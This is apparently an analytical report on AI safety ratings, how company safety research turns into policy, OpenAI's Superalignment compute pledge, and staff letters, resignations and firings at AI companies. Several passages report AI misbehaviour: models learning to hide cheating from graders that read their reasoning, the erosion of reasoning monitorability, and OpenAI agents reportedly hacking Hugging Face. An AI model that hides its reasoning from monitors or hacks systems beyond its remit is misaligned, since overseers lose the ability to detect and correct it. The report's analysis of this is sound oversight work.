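| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

If poor grades had the effect that Chatterji and Toffel found, the companies at the bottom should have gained most. The top three gained 0.15 points on average and the other four gained 0.01. Without xAI, the lower group's average gain was 0.21, so which group gained more depends on one company. The scores are also erratic. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in about five months and then lost 0.55, and these swings probably reflect changes in the indicators, the evidence or the panel more than changes in DeepSeek's conduct.

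In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies that had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. A year later, the institute no longer gave that advice to any of the four, an apparent success. It described the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C-, and Meta's from a D- to a D+.

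These changes are weak evidence that the ratings worked. The institute had also dropped its advice for xAI, whose governance grade had fallen from a C- to an F, so the missing advice doesn't show that a company had followed it. The companies also faced other pressures, including new laws and campaigns by whistleblower groups. OpenAI had published its own policy only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so the scandal, rather than a grade, seems to have prompted the publication.

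Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so without improving at all. In December 2025, xAI was 0.07 points ahead of it and Z.ai 0.02, and both then fell below Meta's old score. Meta's score did rise, by 0.22 points, and the institute credited it with a more detailed framework and with rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. But the institute also observed that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have written its new framework for regulators and improved its grade only as a side effect.

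Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that more than half of them had taken part, after little interest at first. He is in a position to hear about such discussions but has an interest in believing that they matter, and Axios reported no specific decision that the survey had changed. Participation had also stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine for the next one.

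The five companies that answered were not the same in both years, because xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026. At least one of the 2026 respondents had therefore not answered in December. A company that starts answering gives reviewers more evidence, so its grade could rise even if its conduct stayed the same.

xAI's silence probably had the opposite effect. The survey indicator alone could have cost it at most 0.07 points of the 0.52 that it lost between December and July. But nearly half of the survey's questions were about whistleblowing, so by not answering, xAI also gave reviewers less to go on in governance. Other parts of its decline have little to do with the survey, most obviously the reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material.

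The institute gives no reason for xAI's decision. After answering in 2025 and getting a D, the company may have concluded that cooperation wasn't worth the effort. Or perhaps nobody had the job of answering, since reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Either way, a company can respond to a poor AI safety rating by giving the rater less information. The companies that Chatterji and Toffel studied could not do this, because the law required them to report their emissions.

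## How much safety research becomes company policy

None of the ratings tracks safety research from publication into a company's rules. The closest substitute is the count of safety papers in the evidence for the AI Safety Index, which can be compared with each company's framework score. The count is a crude measure, and individual cases show more about where research fails to become policy.

### Counting papers

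The Future of Life Institute counted research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The table's last column gives SaferAI's total score for each company's framework.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan.–May 2026 | Total | Framework score |
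|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 20% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 33% |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 21% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Companies with more safety papers don't consistently have better frameworks, though they should if research regularly led to commitments. Anthropic ranks first on both measures and xAI last, but the order of the companies in between differs. Google DeepMind published more than four times as many papers as Meta but scored one point lower. OpenAI published 12 fewer papers than Google DeepMind but scored 13 points higher. The rank correlation for the five companies with both figures is 0.70. Without xAI it falls to 0.40, and a random ordering of four companies would produce a correlation at least that high more than a third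 of the time.

Paper counts also depend heavily on the rules for counting. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. A paper with a university student as first author and ten co-authors at OpenAI would therefore count only if OpenAI posted it. They also corrected their first version because errors in their code had left out relevant papers.

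A bigger problem is research that companies never publish as papers. A company may hold back a technique that would help its rivals or foreign governments, or its staff may not want to write it up. Delaney and colleagues point out that this varies by subject, because interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, while a paper on defending a model against attacks may help attackers get past the defences. Paper counts therefore probably understate the research closest to the safeguards in a company's products. They can also miss work that appears only online, such as the unfinished research that OpenAI now posts on its alignment blog.

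The share of a company's papers that are about safety can also be misleading. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 (20 percent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 percent). Companies may have the higher share because they care more about safety, but a company also raises its share when it stops publishing the research behind its products, even if it does no more safety research.

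Companies could not have turned much of the research they publish into thresholds. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only nine were about safety evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. Another ten were about robustness, which includes making safeguards hard to defeat. None was mainly about controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

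The field has since moved towards subjects that a framework can regulate more easily. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on robustness, defences, limits on capabilities and threat modelling grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, while research on understanding models fell from 56 to 33 percent. These figures include universities, so they don't show that companies made the same change. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that, up to March 2025, companies had published little on the safety of AI agents and had consistently given low priority to risks that appear after release.

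Figures for staff are even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people produced OpenAI's 28 papers.

### Research that reached a policy, and research that didn't

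Nobody has tracked a representative set of safety findings to see how many became company policy. Companies have more reason to describe research they adopted than research they dropped, so the best-documented cases probably make adoption look more common than it is.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are a clear success, and the commitment came before the research. The company's 2023 policy required stronger protection before it released models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic didn't yet know how to provide all of that protection, so its researchers had to work out how. In early 2025 they described constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. They trained these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. That May, Anthropic released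 Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard and used classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

That success is clearest for the models Anthropic sells. The company told the Future of Life Institute that safeguards on its own staff's use of models depend on the product, the type of harm and the use. The institute's reviewers thought the classifiers and other companies' efforts were "entirely inadequate" for keeping control of very capable AI.

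OpenAI has put its research on written reasoning into practice but has made only a vague commitment to it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If the grader also reads the reasoning and penalises mentions of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In 2025 OpenAI published research on this problem and joined a wider group of researchers in urging developers not to train models on their reasoning in this way.

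OpenAI says it tries to hide its models' reasoning from graders, and in the GPT-5 system card it mentions a commitment to keep that reasoning "as monitorable as possible". In May 2026 it disclosed that graders had accidentally scored some reasoning in models it had already released. It said it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Without the research, OpenAI might not have recognised this as a fault.

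But "as possible" is hard for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute asked companies which of three principles they supported. OpenAI supported caution about training models on their reasoning. It did not select the principle that models should reason in ways people can understand, or the one that companies should disclose how they train that reasoning. It had therefore disclosed the accident without endorsing a general duty to do so. Its framework lists reasoning that people can faithfully interpret as an example of a safeguard, so OpenAI could presumably use other safeguards instead.

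Google DeepMind turned a subject of its safety research into a threshold in Google's safety framework. In an April 2025 paper on the safety of very capable AI, its safety team described two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show either that the model is unable to cause the harm or that the developer's safeguards would catch it if it tried. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published a year later, follows a similar logic. It sets an early-warning threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it does and to understand its own circumstances. An earlier version had treated this area as exploratory.

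Once a model reaches that threshold, Google has to consider how its own staff use the model when it assesses risk. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it says safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning "will be applied". This is firmer than the previous version's promise to research the problem, though the Future of Life Institute does not say that the 2025 paper led to the change. Google still decides what counts as unacceptable, and the institute found no commitment to pause in version 3.1.

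OpenAI's policy also limits its use of one test. In task-specific fine-tuning, testers train a model to excel at something dangerous, such as designing a biological agent, to find out how harmful it could become. OpenAI did this for biology and cyberattacks with its open-weight model gpt-oss and published the results. For GPT-5.5, it instead tested versions trained to help with any request, and said its framework specifies this approach for models whose weights it does not release.

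This distinction is reasonable for ordinary users, who can't retrain a model without its weights, but less convincing for anyone who steals the weights and could retrain the model themselves. The finding reached OpenAI's policy, but whether the policy is strict enough depends on how well the company protects its weights.

One set of OpenAI experiments seems to have changed no published policy. In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people who might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no explicit OpenAI strategy for keeping such systems under control. The experiments were early work on a future problem, and OpenAI dissolved the team within six months of their publication.

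### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, with its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. The team was to work out how to control a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI said it would devote to this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is computing power, mostly from specialised chips.)

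OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years, but it was unclear how much the team should get in any one year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received clear rules for how the 20 percent would be counted. One of his sources said the promise could mean 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the last.

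The words "to date" also limited the promise to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it while giving the team a very small part of its resources. Suppose OpenAI's computing power then doubled every year, and the team got 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. The team's share of current computing power would be 5 percent in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 1.25 in the third and about 0.6 in the fourth.

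Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got an ordinary allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

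A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. An unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that this computing power often came from the company's oldest hardware. If so, the team could do less with its share than the percentage suggests.

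A share of 1 to 2 percent in the first year does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the promise can be read as providing most of the computing power in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI could not break it until 2027, so it was little help to the team in 2024, and the team ceased to exist before the deadline. When US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI described it as an allocation to AI safety over several years, which would let it count work by other teams.

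The team also lost Sutskever, the person best placed to argue for its budget. In November 2023, as a director, he voted to fire Altman as chief executive. After OpenAI rehired Altman, Sutskever left the board and did not return to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it more computing power. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, but one said the team had faced it from the start, which suggests that the dispute over Altman was not the only cause.

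Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's public criticism by saying the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical work on controlling future ones.

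One argument for that choice is that researchers who work beside the people building a model may find it easier to get their methods used than a separate team would. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it did not want to keep the researchers cloistered, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical of the new structure. The drawback is that research with no use in the next model has to compete with research that has one. OpenAI had been budgeting the team's work by the quarter, though Sutskever testified in court in May 2026 that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term" (reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

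A newer pledge is easier to check but still doesn't reserve a fixed amount for safety research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months. That money is part of a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", a category that includes safety research, independent testing and industry standards.

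### Limits on publication

A company can also hold back research before outsiders can ask for a policy based on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

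An embargo on commercially valuable methods may also hold back safety research because, as Delaney and colleagues note, there is no clear boundary between making a model safer and making it more capable. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that Google DeepMind had held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such results could matter to a regulator or a rater even if they revealed no trade secrets.

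The paper counts don't show a fall in Google DeepMind's safety research after these reports. The Future of Life Institute lists nine papers for 2025 and seven for the first five months of 2026, a faster rate than in any full year since 2023. But the total might hardly have changed if reviewers had blocked only the most embarrassing results.

Google had faced a similar dispute before. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Google had also forced out two prominent researchers and rejected their work, which caused a revolt among staff. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, research executives said in early 2021 that they were trying to regain trust and were testing a questionnaire to help scientists through the review. They said most papers would not need extra vetting.

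Companies have some control over outsiders' findings too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers who examine a model before release need its approval to publish details from that period. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards include, and Google DeepMind has the final say over the summaries in its model cards. In its defence, OpenAI says that it shares its summaries with testers so they can check the facts, and that outsiders such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have published their own work. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

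Restrictions on publication make it harder for outsiders to find out whether a company's leaders act on its safety research. They don't prove that leaders ignore the research, since a company could hide a weakness in its model and quietly fix it.

### What stands between a finding and a rule

Some popular research, such as interpretability, has been hard to turn into a rule. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, the systems behind current AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the team now wants to measure progress on more practical tasks that stand in for real safety problems. It could already uncover some models' secret goals, but with a very incomplete understanding of how the models worked. A threshold needs a result that the people deciding on a release can recognise and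 agree on, and if a method finds one hidden goal, they still don't know how many it missed.

Even reliable research needs someone outside the research team who wants to use it. Many people wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Delaney and colleagues describe it as a safety technique that also made models more helpful, so product teams had their own reasons to adopt it. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in companies' incentives to study safety problems that arise between several AI systems, or to build small examples of deceptive models for study. Such research could make a company's models much safer without making its product better.

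A public failure can also create demand for safety research. Company researchers had already published papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, before OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI later added tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that follow a whole conversation and adapt to the model's replies, and it told the Future of Life Institute that these are now part of its standard checks before a launch. It didn't say whether the GPT-4o failure led to the tests, but by then it had seen how such behaviour could harm its product.

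New safety rules often make launches harder. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety tests and its release, and that the model card summary did not mention them. The company does not treat 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its framework, and it pointed to the fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro. A rule requiring new tests after every change would prevent the release of untested changes, but it would delay a model that was otherwise ready. Companies can follow such a rule, since Anthropic and Meta both said that they had released the same version of their latest flagship that they tested.

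A rule in a framework still has to be implemented. When the institute asked how far companies had implemented their frameworks, Google DeepMind said fully, Anthropic and Meta said substantially, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These are the companies' own descriptions. A short or vague framework is also easier to implement fully, so Google DeepMind's answer is compatible with SaferAI's low score for the company's commitments.

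Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks by using a research result as a tool without making it policy. OpenAI's conversation tests may protect users as well as a formal commitment would, and its researchers can improve them without asking executives to rewrite a policy. But OpenAI may drop the tests, like any practice it hasn't committed to, if they threaten to delay a launch.

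## What staff say and do

A company's safety framework lists what its leaders agreed to, but not what its researchers asked for and didn't get. Some researchers have described those disputes in open letters, resignation statements and complaints about their treatment. Their testimony is good evidence of what they believe, weaker evidence of what their company did, and even weaker evidence about colleagues who kept quiet.

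### Open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "Right to Warn". The Hill reported that six stayed anonymous, and the New York Post (2024) counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the signatories. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support an anonymous channel for warning regulators and the public, and not to retaliate. OpenAI replied that it had a proven record of not releasing products until the necessary safeguards were in place.

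A letter published on 28 July 2026 drew almost ninety times as many names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work.

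The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories work at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.

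Many of the signatories run these companies, including Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements in support, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support from leaders makes it hard to divide the companies simply into worried staff and reckless leaders.

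However, the letter was easy to sign. It doesn't call for a pause or ask anything of the companies themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi, who supports the letter, praises the drafting for this reason. People who wanted the tools to exist could sign even if they thought it was too early to use them, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. OpenAI's statement, which Zvi quotes, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

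The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The letter doesn't ask companies to do this, so an executive could sign it without delaying any releases. A researcher who wanted much stricter limits could also sign it.

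The letter better supports another explanation of the gap between research and commitments, which is that staff and leaders want similar limits but won't accept them while rivals aren't bound by them. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But the organisers wrote a text that both groups could accept, so agreeing to it doesn't show how far staff and leaders agree on anything more demanding. Encode AI, one of the organisers, was founded by Sneha Revanur, who also reviews companies for the AI Safety Index.

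Staff have been less successful when they opposed something their employers wanted. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on work that Anthropic had refused. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accused the government of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Both companies later made deals for the Pentagon's classified networks.

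### Resignations

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he gave unusually specific reasons. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had struggled for computing power, and that he had disagreed for some time with the leadership about the company's priorities. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report, adds that he wanted more work on security, monitoring and effects on society. Later reporting confirmed the shortage of computing power. His claim about products is a judgment, and Altman and Greg Brockman responded to it by defending OpenAI's approach to safety.

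Leike was one of eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But OpenAI had fired two of the eight over alleged leaks, and the article quotes safety reasons from only two others, Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

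Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they do it under, not fake.

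Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, compared them in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but thought that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He also said that executives and senior researchers voiced fears in private that they toned down for the press. If that's true, which outsiders can't easily check, leaders differ from their researchers less in what they believe than in what they say publicly.

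Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that "Jacob is correct here" about the fear of extinction, and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) argues that this resignation differed from earlier ones because people still at the company publicly agreed. Hubinger was giving a personal view, but the AI Safety Index panel also found no explicit strategy at any company for controlling very capable AI.

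Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after only four months, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was concerned about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did not point to a broken promise, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic behaved irresponsibly. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence about what researchers fear than about how Anthropic treats its safety rules.

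Several people left Google DeepMind over a more concrete complaint, that Google's Pentagon deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, announced in July 2026 that he had resigned for this reason. Before resigning, he reportedly got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says those statements don't bind the company.

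Two more employees, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, quit in October over military work. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes a contract between Google and the Pentagon that allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts the same two uses unless there is appropriate human oversight and control. Kirsch objected that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and little ability to see them. If he is right, even Google would struggle to tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the limits, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

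Other departures are weaker evidence about any particular company. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that the world was in "peril". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported departures from OpenAI the same week. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit that autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run their laboratories like nuclear plants (summarised in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin, 2026). The merits of his proposal don't depend on what OpenAI did while he worked there.

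### The firings at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. They had been pressing for a commitment based on safety research. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and Wang was a co-author. By August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

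On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had written a similar proposal and had helped METR investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He denies leaking anything to The Information. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, includes both sides' accounts of the dispute.

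| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself |

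Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and that talking to METR was his job, because he was the main technical contact for its investigation. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the company had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. The leaders said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They didn't say what the breach was in their statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full.

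In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person although OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. He acknowledges that the firings seem to have begun with the leak investigation. That would explain the timing even if OpenAI had no wish to punish dissent. But investigators looking for a leak will first suspect researchers who work closely with outsiders, so even a genuine investigation could most affect those who press for outside scrutiny. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing its evidence to an independent person both sides trust.

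Despite the dispute, OpenAI's research leaders came close to Balesni's proposal when they wrote that keeping models monitorable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but they didn't make one in their statement. Researchers and executives both accept the finding, but it had still not become a rule, apparently because each company would want the others to adopt it as well.

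OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Similar allegations two years apart don't prove a policy of retaliation, but employees may still suspect one.

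Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Clear rules could prevent some of this. Anthropic gave METR's staff access like that of its own employees, and told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has also run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

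### Whistleblowing policies and gag clauses

A whistleblowing policy explains how staff can report wrongdoing, who will investigate and what protects them from retaliation. OpenAI was the first company in the AI Safety Index to publish its policy in full. But an employee who wants to warn the public must also consider the contract they signed, and raters rarely see those contracts.

OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms show why the contract matters as well as the company's policy on raising concerns. The terms restricted people from criticising the company, and Kokotajlo said that he gave up equity in OpenAI to remain free to criticise it.

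A similar clause at Google DeepMind became public in October 2026. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch then posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024, and said it had no exemption for legally protected disclosures. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action by the company (summarised in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*). This is one of the best-documented staff complaints at any of these companies.

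British law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and concern something like a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. A general warning that a company is moving too fast might not qualify. Even workers whom the law protects may not want to test it in court. One employee suspected that an unenforceable clause was meant "to basically intimidate people", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

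On 30 October, nine days after Liguori's interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson then said that new contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. Existing contracts still contain the clause, so employees who signed them have no binding commitment, only an internal assurance that Google could withdraw. Google also says that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels.

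The AI Safety Index had raised Google DeepMind's governance grade from a D to a C- over the preceding year. Its reviewers finished gathering evidence months before the clause became public, so they may not have known about it. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, though they found the quality of its whistleblowing policy reasonable. A rater that asked companies for their standard employment and exit agreements, as well as their policies, could catch both problems.

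### Who speaks and who stays silent

The share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is hard to estimate because it depends on whom we count, and Google and Microsoft employ many people who have nothing to do with frontier models. The 1,324 signatories would be about 13 percent of frontier AI staff if the companies had 10,000 such staff in total, and about 3 percent if they had 40,000. People who didn't sign might have opposed the letter, thought it too weak, or never read it.

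A much larger share of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting their chief executive. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of them demanded his return, according to Transformer. Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Some of the company's most safety-minded people may therefore have disagreed with most of their colleagues as well as their leaders. The letter probably also overstates the enthusiasm for Altman, since it takes some courage not to sign when nearly everyone else has.

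Resignations are even harder to generalise from, because we hear only from the people who chose to leave and explain why. Suppose ten people at a company of 4,000 publicly accuse its leaders of neglecting safety. If one in five employees who believed this would say so publicly, 50 people believe it, or about 1 percent of the staff. If only one in 200 would, 2,000 people believe it, or half the staff.

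Fear of reprisal makes the second case more plausible. Almost half the signatories of the 2024 letter criticising their employers' agreements hid their names. In 2026 the most prominent signatories gave their names and job titles, but they were signing something that two of the employers endorsed. But people who resign over safety are likely to be among the most worried, and reporters are more likely to interview them than people who leave for a better salary. These biases point in opposite directions, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

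Equity (shares or options in their company) can also keep staff quiet, since bad publicity may reduce its value. Coxon gave up money by resigning from Anthropic two months before his equity there would have vested (become his to keep). He still held equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised, and Zvi later noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. This makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for financial gain, though his forecast could be sincere and still be wrong.

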